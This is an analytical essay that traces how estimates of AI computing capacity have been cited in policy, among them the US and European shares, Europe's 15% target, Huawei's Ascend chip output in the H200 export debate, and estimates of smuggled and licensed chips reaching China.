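This omission did little harm to his argument, because the United States would be well ahead under any plausible correction. The word "accumulated" is a bigger problem because it suggests ownership, while the 75% is counted by location. A cluster's owner may be based in another country, and its users may be in a third, since many clusters rent out capacity over the internet. Epoch AI, for example, assigns Stargate UAE, a planned cluster in Abu Dhabi, to the United Arab Emirates but lists OpenAI as its user. Counting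 by owner would probably raise the American share, since American cloud companies run data centres in many countries. Counting by user would credit China with any chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The phrase "AI computing power" is also slightly inaccurate, because many machines in the dataset have chips that could run AI but do unrelated work. Epoch AI renamed the dataset from "AI Supercomputers" to "GPU Clusters" for this reason.

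Some official users have been more careful. Federal Reserve staff, for example, labelled Epoch AI's Chinese figures as lower bounds. In Europe, the document officials received included the caveat, but not in the part they were most likely to read.

### Europe's 5%

In July 2025, the European Commission was collecting evidence for a law to expand Europe's computing capacity. Shamir and Negele (2025), in *RAND Europe's response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act call*, gave it national shares of AI compute from the same dataset: 74.4% for the United States, 14.1% for China and 4.8% for the EU. They wrote in the executive summary, without qualification, that the EU "holds" 4.8%. They warned only in the main text that the study captured just 10% to 20% of AI supercomputers and over-represented government machines. The summary lacked this warning even though Pilz and his co-author Lennart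 Heim, who knew the data's limits, had both given feedback on the submission.

Europe's share is the least certain of the three. If the dataset covers the EU as well as it covers the world, the 50,000 H100-equivalents in the sample imply a true total of 250,000 to 500,000. But the sample is so small that adding just one of the EU's planned "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 advanced chips, would at least triple the recorded total. The 4.8% figure is also too high if public clusters, which the dataset over-represents, make up more of Europe's capacity than of America's.

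Over the next year and a half, commentators repeatedly gave Europe's share as 5%, usually without a range. In *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot* (2026), Judith Dada wrote that Europe hosted only 5% of global AI compute and America more than 75%, and proposed raising Europe's share to 20% within five years. Semafor's *Europe at risk of AI-driven irrelevance* reported that a group of policy thinkers also put Europe at 5% but the United States at 80%. The higher American figure may come from newer data, but Semafor gives no source for it.

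In September 2026, a group that included the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager also started from 5%. They asked Europe to commit €100 billion to computing capacity and attract another €1.5 trillion from private investors. *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the 5% as a share of the world's "AI data centre capacity", which the industry usually measures in electrical power rather than computing speed. The territory had also become vaguer, since Shamir and Negele's figure was for the EU, while later writers mostly referred to Europe, which may or may not include Britain.

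If these writers were still relying on the original dataset, their figures were out of date. The dataset gave national shares as of March 2025, and Pilz and colleagues had warned that those shares could change dramatically. Epoch AI has since retired the dataset and directs readers to a newer database of large data centres.

The Commission received the 5% figure again on 30 November 2026, when Jim Hagemann Snabe, its special envoy for industrial AI and the chairman of Siemens, presented a blueprint for European industry. Fakti's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China* reports that he proposed raising Europe's share of global AI computing capacity from "less than 5%" to 15% by 2030. Mediafax's *Europa poate învinge SUA și China în cursa inteligenței artificiale industriale*, which drew on the *Financial Times*, gives the baseline as about 5%. Neither outlet names a source for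 the baseline.

The most likely source of the 5% figure is RAND Europe's 4.8%, which rounds to 5% and came with the same target and deadline. But this evidence is circumstantial, and by November 2026 Snabe's team could have found 5% in several other places or calculated it from newer data.

### The 15% target

Shamir and Negele proposed that the EU aim for 10% of the world's AI compute by 2028 and 15% by 2030, as an alternative to the Commission's plan to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. They objected that many data centres do no AI work, and that comparing Europe with its own past would not show whether it was keeping up with its rivals.

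They explained the choice of 15% in a footnote. The EU has about 14% of world GDP, 6% of the world's population and 18% of computer science publications, so 15% seemed to them reasonable and ambitious. This is a judgement about Europe's proper place in the world, so the Commission cannot use it to work out how much compute European companies and governments will need.

A target expressed as a share is also much harder to reach than it sounds, because the rest of the world is building too. Tech.eu's *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026) described the Aghion and Vestager plan as tripling Europe's computing capacity from 5% to 15%. If world capacity quadruples by 2030, Europe will need 12 times its current capacity to reach a 15% share.

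RAND's own projections imply even faster growth. RAND assumes that exponential growth continues and projects that the world's AI data centres will need 327 gigawatts of power in 2030. Fifteen percent of that is 49 gigawatts. According to Adevărul's *Europa vrea să recupereze decalajul față de SUA și China în inteligența*, Snabe's blueprint estimates that by the end of 2026 two American sites, with 2.4 gigawatts between them, will have more AI capacity than all of Europe. Europe's capacity would therefore have to grow about twentyfold in four years. If world demand were half as large, Europe would need only about 25 gigawatts. The size of the target depends entirely on this forecast, and an error in the 5% baseline affects only how much Europe has to grow to reach it.

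The Commission's June 2026 proposal used gigawatts instead. The National's *Making our own choices* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted to raise data-centre capacity to 65 gigawatts within a decade, and expected it to grow from about 12 gigawatts in 2025 to 28 by 2030. These figures include data centres that do no AI work, yet the 28 gigawatts would still fall well short of the 49 that RAND's projection implies for AI alone. A target in gigawatts can be set without estimating a world total, but it doesn't show how much computing Europe gets from each gigawatt or whether Europe is catching up.

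Press coverage also made the blueprint's status unclear. As Fakti notes, the document is advisory, the Commission has not adopted it as a strategy, and a public consultation runs until 22 January 2027. Yet the headline of Cuomo (2026), *Commissione UE punta al 15% di capacità di calcolo al 2030*, presents the 15% target as the Commission's own plan, and the article names Snabe as the plan's author only below the headline. IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026) also attributes the target to the Commission, and describes it as a share of "global computing capacity", which is a much larger total than AI compute.

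The Commission will assess progress on the blueprint in March 2027, according to StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI și alte propuneri de valorificare a inteligenței*. It will need a current world total to tell whether Europe is closer to 15%. Shamir and Negele recommended that the EU's AI Office strengthen its own monitoring of compute and adjust the targets as the data changed. Without stronger monitoring, the Commission will have to judge progress using more outside estimates like the one that put Europe at 4.8%.

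## Huawei's chip output and the US decision to sell H200 chips to China

Estimates of Huawei's chip output became part of the argument over the US decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. President Trump announced the decision on 8 December 2025, and it took effect within weeks. US export controls had previously blocked these sales. Only approved customers could buy the chip, and the US government would take a 25% surcharge, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reported.

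Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. SMIC, China's leading contract chip maker, manufactures most of them. Refusing to sell H200s to Chinese companies would cost Nvidia revenue and do little for American security if Huawei could soon make as many good chips as those companies wanted. If it could not, H200s would relieve a shortage. Estimates of Huawei's output for 2025 ranged from 200,000 chips to 1 million.

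### Estimates for 2025

The lowest figure came from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said in early June 2025 that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips. TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China's Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025) described these as chips for uses such as AI training or smartphones. The figure can't include smartphone chips, because Huawei's phones sell in the tens of millions and it has been putting advanced chips in them since 2023.

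On 12 June, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. He also told lawmakers not to take comfort from that figure, because China was catching up quickly. Bloomberg's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported his upper limit as "just 200,000". The Commerce Department appears never to have published the method behind his estimate.

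Reporters and analysts mostly gave much higher figures. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000 Ascend 910B and 910C chips, its two main models. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) relayed a forecast by Vijay Rakesh, an analyst at Mizuho Securities, who thought that only about 30% of 910Cs came out of the factory working. Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated 350,000 of each model, according to Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) put the total at 805,000 chips, including 653,000 910Cs.

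Nvidia gave the highest figure, estimating in a report it presented to the US government in 2025 that Huawei would sell 1 million AI chips that year. The Wire China later reviewed the report.

| Who gave the figure | Huawei's output in 2025 | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department (Kessler) | At or below 200,000 | Ascend production capacity |
| Bloomberg's sources | About 300,000 | 910Cs only |
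| Mizuho | 700,000 | Shipments of all 910-series chips |
| Bernstein | 700,000 | 910Bs and 910Cs |
| *Wall Street Journal* | More than 800,000 | Deliveries of 910Bs and 910Cs |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | Shipments, including chips with dies from Taiwan |
| Nvidia | 1 million | AI chips sold |

### Dies, chips and capacity

The main components of an Ascend chip are logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply the data. The 910B has one logic die and the newer 910C has two, so a count of logic dies is one to two times the count of finished chips.

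Some of the estimates agree more closely than they seem to once dies are distinguished from finished chips. Bloomberg's sources expected about 1 million dies in 2025, according to SemiWiki, and about 300,000 910Cs, which would use 600,000 dies at two per chip. If the other 400,000 dies went into single-die chips, Huawei would make about 700,000 chips in all, which matches the estimates from Mizuho and Bernstein. The figures of 1 million dies, 700,000 chips and 300,000 910Cs can therefore all describe the same year's production, though a reader could easily mistake them for rival estimates.

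The same confusion affected the count of dies that Huawei had obtained from Taiwan's TSMC in breach of US export controls. Government sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies, enough for about 1 million 910Cs at two dies each. CSIS estimated about 750,000 910Cs, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. That estimate allows for a quarter of the dies to fail or go elsewhere. Patel and colleagues put TSMC's total at more than 2.9 million dies, enough for at most 1.45 million 910Cs.

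In his December letter for the House Select Committee on China, John Moolenaar described TSMC's output as "nearly three million chips". Engineers sometimes call a single die a chip, but most readers would picture three million finished products. Nvidia's report also cited a Reuters figure of 2 to 3 million TSMC-made AI chips in Huawei's stockpile. Moolenaar used his figure to show how badly Huawei had needed foreign factories, Nvidia used its figure to show how strong a competitor Huawei was, and counting chips rather than dies made both arguments sound stronger.

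Kessler's figure of 200,000 was for production capacity, but Huawei could ship more chips than China could make in a year by using up foreign parts. TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910C and found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips with an entirely Chinese supply chain. If so, Kessler's figure could have been about right, but lawmakers couldn't tell from it how many Ascend chips Chinese companies would receive that year.

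Patel and colleagues thought memory was the real limit on Huawei's output. They estimated that Chinese buyers had stockpiled 13 million HBM stacks, mostly before US controls took full effect at the end of 2024. That was enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, which use eight stacks each. Once the stockpile ran out, Huawei would depend on the Chinese memory maker CXMT, which they expected to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million that year if memory were unlimited. Their 2026 forecast was therefore almost 20 times higher if a reader left out the memory limit.

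Even an expert critic of the H200 sale mixed up these figures. Chris McGuire, who had helped design the US chip controls as a government official, wrote in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025) that SemiAnalysis expected up to 1.5 million dies but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. The SemiAnalysis article gives the low figure for 2026 and puts finished chips in 2025 at 805,000. McGuire also described 800,000 as double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis and the *Wall Street Journal* had both already published slightly higher figures.

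### From Nvidia's report to the White House

Nvidia's report cited outside estimates of Huawei's capabilities from CSIS, SemiAnalysis, Bernstein, Morgan Stanley and others, and contained no new modelling. An official who checked Nvidia's figures against those sources would therefore have learned only whether Nvidia had copied them correctly.

The report also left out some of its sources' conclusions. Nvidia warned that Huawei's stockpile and SMIC's growing capacity gave Huawei "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand". But Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote in September 2025 that Nvidia and AMD would have practically no competition in China once the foreign memory ran out. Lennart Heim, a chip policy researcher, asked why Huawei would have gone to TSMC for dies if it could have made that many itself. He told The Wire China that a stockpile of 2 to 3 million chips was tiny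 compared with US output, which he estimated at more than 60 million 910C-equivalents over 2025 and 2026.

The Wire China writes that Nvidia's pitch and the personal diplomacy of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, worked. The sequence of events fits that account but doesn't show whether the report changed anyone's mind or which of its figures officials believed.

The public account of the White House's reasoning comes mainly from Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025). According to one person familiar with the deliberations, Trump concluded that selling H200s carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. Officials had considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to selling it everything to overwhelm Huawei. They had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's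 NVL72, and that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026.

News reports soon described the single source as more than one. Axios' *What to know about Nvidia's Chinese competitors* (2025) attributed the account to "sources". Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* used the plural in one paragraph and "the insider" in another. Moolenaar was more careful and quoted a passage that kept the singular "the person said".

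David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had backed the sale as a way to challenge Huawei in its home market, according to Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Competition with Huawei therefore probably mattered to the decision. But this does not confirm that officials believed the estimate of Huawei's chip output, or that a lower one would have changed their decision.

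The estimate of a few million is also hard to trace to a published source. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a September Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. Nvidia's report projected that SMIC would reach 50,000 a month, which is also 600,000 a year. Officials would have got a much higher number by counting SMIC's potential output of dies and ignoring the memory shortage, or by adding the TSMC stockpile. They may also have had intelligence that outsiders lack, but nobody outside the government can tell how they reached the estimate without a published calculation.

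In June, Commerce Department officials testified about Huawei's chip output, presenting a figure of 200,000 chips for 2025 as a sign that export controls were limiting China. Six months later, an estimate for 2026 that was at least ten times as high reportedly helped to justify relaxing those controls. The estimates covered different years, but Huawei reportedly planned only to double its output of 910Cs.

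### One system against total output

The comparison between CloudMatrix 384 and NVL72 was accurate but incomplete. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* explains that Huawei connects 384 Ascend 910Cs into one system, while Nvidia's NVL72 contains 72 Blackwell chips. Each 910C has about a third of a Blackwell's performance, but Huawei uses more than five times as many, so the whole system reaches about 300 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, almost double the NVL72's speed.

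But each system takes far more chips and electricity. CloudMatrix 384 uses nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. It does only about half as much computing per unit of electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so the number of chips is the bigger constraint. If Huawei made 600,000 910Cs a year and used them all in these systems, it could build about 1,560 systems a year.

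Moolenaar made this objection in his letter. He argued that total computing power mattered more than the speed of a single server. Some of his other evidence was weaker. He wrote that Huawei's next chip, the 910D, was a step backward, and cited an article on the financial website AInvest.com. The *Wall Street Journal* had earlier described the 910D as Huawei's most advanced AI chip. Huawei's roadmap does show a drop in TPP, the performance score used in US export controls, but for a different chip, the Ascend 950.

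McGuire calculated the totals by multiplying each company's chip output by its chips' TPP:

total computing power = number of chips × TPP per chip

A 910C peaks at about 800 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 12,800, the figure the South China Morning Post cites from Bernstein. That is about 80% of an H200's TPP. McGuire assumed that in 2025 Huawei would make 800,000 910Cs and Nvidia would make 4.5 million chips, most of them Blackwells. Huawei would then make 18% as many chips as Nvidia, but because the average Nvidia chip has more than three times the TPP of a 910C, Huawei's total computing power would be only about 5% of Nvidia's.

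This result holds for all the published estimates. Even if every chip were a 910C, Huawei would have about 1.3% of Nvidia's total using the Commerce Department's estimate of 200,000 chips, and 6.6% using Nvidia's figure of 1 million. McGuire's mistake about SemiAnalysis affects his middle estimate of under 3%, which assumes 400,000 chips, but not his main conclusion. He also used advertised speeds, which probably favor Huawei. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C achieved only 60% of an H100's performance in practice.

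Comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's worldwide output is the right way to judge whether Huawei could supply the world, as Nvidia's report suggested. The comparison is less useful for judging how much Huawei matters in China, where it sells most of its chips. IDC estimated that about 4 million AI chips shipped in China in 2025 and that Chinese companies supplied 41% of them, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market*.

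Officials deciding on the H200 sale also needed to know how much it would add to what China could make itself, and the estimates give very different answers. If Huawei made three million 910Cs in 2026, one reading of "a few million", they would equal 2.4 million H100s, at about 0.8 H100-equivalents each. Adding three million H200s, the number in one of McGuire's scenarios, would bring the total to 5.4 million H100-equivalents, a little more than double. If Huawei made only the 600,000 910Cs in its reported plan, the same sale would raise the total from 0.48 million to 3.48 million, or about sevenfold. An official who believed the higher estimate could reasonably think the sale would change much less.

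### The case for selling

Nvidia and the administration also made arguments that did not depend on Huawei matching Nvidia's output. Nvidia warned in its report that if the company stayed out of China, "Huawei production and sales will soar". White House spokesman Kush Desai told Bloomberg that the administration wanted American technology to dominate without compromising national security. According to World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增*, Lutnick had argued that selling China Nvidia's "fourth best" product would keep the country dependent on American technology.

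This argument rests on software. Most AI developers write programs with CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its chips. Huawei's alternative, CANN, is much less mature. According to Epoch AI, when DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help but still could not complete a training run. But export controls push more Chinese developers onto Ascends, and those developers find faults that Huawei can fix. Selling them Nvidia chips could slow Huawei's improvements.

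H200s may not take much business from Huawei while it is short of chips. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in July 2026 that Huawei's planned output of its newest chips was still far below demand, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that production capacity would be the main constraint on Chinese AI chips through 2028. If Huawei can sell everything it makes, imported chips mostly add to China's computing power. Patel and colleagues also argue that China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the controls and would continue whether or not Nvidia could sell there. On this view, Nvidia's chips would help Chinese AI companies until domestic production caught up.

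The disagreement therefore depends on how much CUDA would delay Huawei in the long run and how much Chinese developers could do with extra chips in the short run, and the number of chips Huawei makes doesn't determine either on its own.

On 12 December, four days after Trump's announcement, Sacks cited news reports and said that China was rejecting the H200 in favour of its own chips. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that senior Chinese officials had found Lutnick's remark insulting and that regulators had privately told companies to stop buying from Nvidia. China's response weakens the claim that sales would keep it using American technology, because the Chinese government can refuse the chips. Gregory Allen, an expert on semiconductor controls who supports them, told *The Wire China* that Nvidia's exaggerations had damaged its credibility in Congress.

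### The January 2026 rule

On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security implemented the decision through its rule on case-by-case licensing. The rule relies on numbers that officials can check much more easily than Huawei's output. Besides limiting TPP and memory bandwidth, it caps a company's exports to China and Macau at 50% of what it has shipped for use in the United States. The preamble applies the cap to shipments and the regulation itself applies it to total TPP, but for a single chip model the two limits are equivalent.

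If Nvidia had shipped 2 million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 1 million to China. This makes McGuire's scenario of 3 million exports in 2026 unlikely, because it would require 6 million American H200s. By late 2025, Nvidia had shipped only about 4 million Hopper chips of all kinds outside China. Officials can calculate the cap from a company's sales records, even if nobody knows how many chips Huawei makes.

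Each shipment must also pass a test in the United States by a laboratory that is headquartered there and has no financial stake in the buyer or seller. The laboratory selects a sample of chips from each batch and checks that their TPP, memory and connection speeds match the licence application. Exporters must describe how the buyer will screen its customers and list remote users in China and several other countries.

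The test confirms what Nvidia is exporting, but it provides no evidence about what China already has, which was the more disputed part of the argument. The rule aims in part to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, but it does not mention Huawei or estimate its output. The bureau did estimate that it would receive 100 more applications a year and that each form would take 29.7 minutes to fill in.

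The bureau also did not have to ask for public comments before the rule took effect, because US law exempts export-control rules from that requirement. During a comment period, chip analysts could have questioned the reported estimate of a few million on the record, and officials might have had to explain which figure they believed and what it counted. Even so, the policy might not have changed.

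In his letter of 12 December, Moolenaar separately requested a briefing on the evidence and analysis behind the decision. He asked for it by 15 January, which turned out to be the day the rule took effect. Moolenaar (2026) wrote again on 14 January to request a briefing by 25 January on whether American companies would have enough high-bandwidth memory if Nvidia filled Chinese orders. In a third letter, on 28 January, Moolenaar's committee, which also calls itself the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), questioned Nvidia's work with DeepSeek. Neither the committee nor the Commerce Department appears to have said publicly whether the briefing on the original decision took place.

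### Later estimates for 2025 and 2026

Later estimates for 2025 were close to 800,000 Huawei chips. IDC counted about 812,000 shipped, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*, and Epoch AI estimates 800,000. Both are unaudited outside estimates. Epoch AI relied heavily on SemiAnalysis, so its agreement with SemiAnalysis's figure of 805,000 adds little support for that figure. IDC's count offers better support.

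By this standard, Nvidia's estimate of 1 million was about 25% too high. The Commerce Department's 200,000 was too low by a factor of four if Kessler meant all Ascends. Nvidia, the company with the most to gain, gave officials a better count of Huawei's chips than their own department did. The claim that Huawei could satisfy world demand was what misled, because Huawei made so few chips and each was much weaker than Nvidia's best.

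Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, nearly double the previous year's total. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the same figure in July. The two figures are not fully independent, because both include about 750,000 Ascend 950s that Huawei reportedly planned to make, and both will be too high if Huawei misses that target.

Neither figure supports the officials' reported estimate of a few million 910Cs. Epoch AI expects only about 430,000 of them in 2026. The largest group is the 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which use slower memory that is easier to make in China. Patel and colleagues had expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026 without smuggled memory, partly because they assumed it would keep using HBM. Huawei instead designed a chip that doesn't need HBM, which raised the number of chips but lowered their performance.

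Huawei's increase is smaller when measured in computing power. Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output rise by about two-thirds, from about 530,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 to 880,000 in 2026. Epoch expects Nvidia to produce 23 million in 2026, which would put Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's output, or 6% at the high end of the range. Three million H200s would have provided more than three times as much computing power as Huawei's expected output that year.

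The least certain part of the 2026 estimate is the amount of smuggled memory. Epoch AI infers this amount from unusual jumps in revenue at two Samsung distributors, assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte, and assigns 80% of the memory to Huawei. About 230,000 of the estimated 1.5 million chips depend on this calculation, which Epoch AI describes as highly speculative.

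## Smuggled and licensed chips

China also gets AI chips from abroad, some through smugglers and some under American export licences. Nobody records the smuggled chips, so researchers estimate them from court cases, news reports and trade data. The US government records licences, but it withheld the figures for the H200 and similar chips until November 2026. Before then, analysts mostly calculated how many chips the rules would allow, but far fewer appear to have arrived.

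### The estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips

In May 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. A month later, Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress, "It's happening. It's a fact." Court cases support Kessler, but they don't show how much smuggling there is. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists one case in which, according to a plea deal, 1,776 H100s probably reached China.

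The best-known estimate of chip smuggling comes from Grunewald and Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper for the think tank CNAS. Its median estimate is that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI later gave the paper's 90% range as 17,000 to 772,000, so the top is about 45 times the bottom.

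Most of the estimate comes from multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported about 70 sellers and verified 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist assumed the true number could be half or double that, and used a range of 38 to 150. For sales, they assumed 17 to 1,000 chips per seller per month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. If each number is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low, its middle value is the square root of the two ends multiplied together:

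√(38 × 150) × √(204 × 12,000) ≈ 75 sellers × 1,565 chips ≈ 118,000 chips

They also gave a 20% chance that cloud companies outside China were diverting large orders, and that assumption probably accounts for most of the gap between this result and 140,000.

The weak input is the number of chips each seller sold. Sellers in the news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected averaged about 200 chips a year, the bottom of their range. At that rate, seventy sellers would have sold 14,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist set the range higher because reporters had also found single orders of 2,000 chips or more and had probably missed the largest operations. That is reasonable, but it means no reporter saw most of the 140,000 chips. They also acknowledged that they focused their model on how smuggling could succeed and so probably understated the difficulties.

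As a rough check, Grunewald and Fist searched Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for servers with banned chips and 75 for single chips. Among sellers who stated their stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for single-chip listings, which implies a total of nearly 100,000. They called this data patchy and probably unreliable, since some listings may be fake.

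Their wording also varies within the paper. In one passage, the evidence "strongly suggests" that smugglers brought in at least 100,000 chips, but in another this is only "more likely than not", which fits their range much better. Such estimates can also change quickly. In CNAS (2023), they guessed that smugglers would bring in hundreds of chips that year, or possibly a few thousand, and gave a 50% chance of more than 12,500 in 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort. Their later median estimate for 2024 was 11 times the 12,500 figure.

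### The number without its range

CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025), the press release for the paper, gave the range before the median. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, left out the range. Its campaign page says smugglers brought an estimated 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, into China in 2024. It also says Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips a year, so a reader would conclude that smuggling adds 70% to Huawei's output. Using the full 90% range, smuggling could add anywhere from 9% to almost 390%. The comparison also mixes years, because the 200,000 is the Commerce Department's disputed upper limit for Huawei's capacity in 2025.

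The bill would require exporters to verify where their chips are. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, a month before the estimate came out, so the estimate supported the campaign but cannot have prompted the bill. Leaving out the range probably matters little for this decision. Even 10,000 chips would be worth about $360 million at the lower of the campaign's prices, several times the $55 million the bureau spent on export enforcement in 2024. The omission matters much more to anyone estimating China's computing power, because by Grunewald and Fist's calculation, smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024.

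### Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue

Grunewald and Fist also cited Nvidia's accounts. They wrote that exports to Singapore made up 18% of the company's revenue in 2024, and that Singapore and its neighbours were unlikely to need so many chips. They concluded that a reasonable share was really going to China.

The 18% was the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore, not the share shipped there. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia sorted revenue by billing address. It said customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices and that shipments to Singapore were less than 2% of revenue.

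Some members of Congress also took Singapore's share of revenue as a sign that chips were passing through to China. In January 2025, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the leading Republican and Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, asked the White House to consider strict licensing for countries like Singapore unless they cracked down on such shipments.

Their suspicion had better evidence behind it than the revenue figure. Singapore's police arrested three people suspected of misrepresenting the destination of AI servers worth $390 million, though that was less than 2% of what Nvidia billed to Singapore that year.

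### Newer estimates of smuggling

Epoch AI published a higher estimate in April 2026. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It also estimates that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. Smuggled chips would therefore make up about a third of China's total at the median, 19% at the bottom of the range and 57% at the top.

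One of the two calculations behind the estimate starts from alleged cases of chips leaving legal supply chains, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two unproven cases account for almost 90% of that: the US indictment of several Supermicro employees, and chips that appear to be missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company.

The adjustment for undetected smuggling is the largest source of uncertainty. Epoch AI assumes that reporters and investigators detect between 10% and 80% of smuggling, although a footnote gives the upper limit as 60%. Its median of about 25% is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. A detection rate of 10% implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80%.

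The other calculation counts sellers in China and multiplies by their sales, as Grunewald and Fist did. Its median is 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the calculation based on alleged cases. Epoch AI averages random draws from the two calculations, which produces a narrower range than either has alone. Some of that extra precision may be false, because both calculations use several of the same cases as evidence.

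Agreement between research groups is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their estimates share inputs. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, well within Epoch AI's range, but he started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions about sellers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that the US government secretly has a credible estimate of its own.

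Customs data provide a more independent check. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but trade records can also differ for reasons other than smuggling, and these data cover only one route. That amount would buy roughly 100,000 chips at about $31,000 each, the price implied by the Supermicro case.

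The day after publishing its smuggling estimate, Epoch AI added it to its data on who owns the world's AI chips. Anyone who takes China's total from that data is also relying on the smuggling estimate's guess about detection rates.

### Forecasts of licensed sales

CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) turned the January 2026 rule's cap, half of US shipments, into a number of chips:

H200s sold × US share × 50% = 2 million × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000

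Adding AMD's MI325X, the other main chip affected, raised the total to about 890,000 H200-equivalents. The 2 million figure was a guess at how many of the 4.3 million Hopper chips in Epoch AI's sales data were H200s. The 85% figure came from Pilz and colleagues' dataset of clusters. That dataset covers China unevenly, but this doesn't affect the calculation, which compares the United States only with countries other than China.

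Other analysts started from similar estimates of American sales and, unsurprisingly, got similar answers. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) estimated that the rule could allow 787,000 to 1 million H200s. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* put the cap at around 1 million, plus potentially another million H100s.

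The analysts also compared these numbers with what China could produce domestically. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that 1 million H200s would add 250% to the AI compute China installed in 2026, which implies domestic production of about 400,000 H200-equivalents. CNAS used 390,000, the average of a SemiAnalysis forecast and one reported by Bloomberg that was more than twice as high. Epoch AI now expects 880,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei alone, and a million H200s would add only about 114% to that.

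All these figures were limits on what the rule would allow, but readers can easily mistake a limit for a forecast. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), said Nvidia could easily reach the 890,000 cap if the government approved its licences. McGuire, writing before the rule, considered a much larger scenario of 3 million H200s and calculated that such sales would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

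*Where will China get its compute in 2026?*, published in the newsletter The Substrate, predicted that China would acquire the equivalent of 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips from all sources, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. Legal H200s would provide about 60% of the total and Huawei chips made in China about 25%. A B300 is about as powerful as 2.5 H100s, so the forecast implies roughly 480,000 legal H200s.

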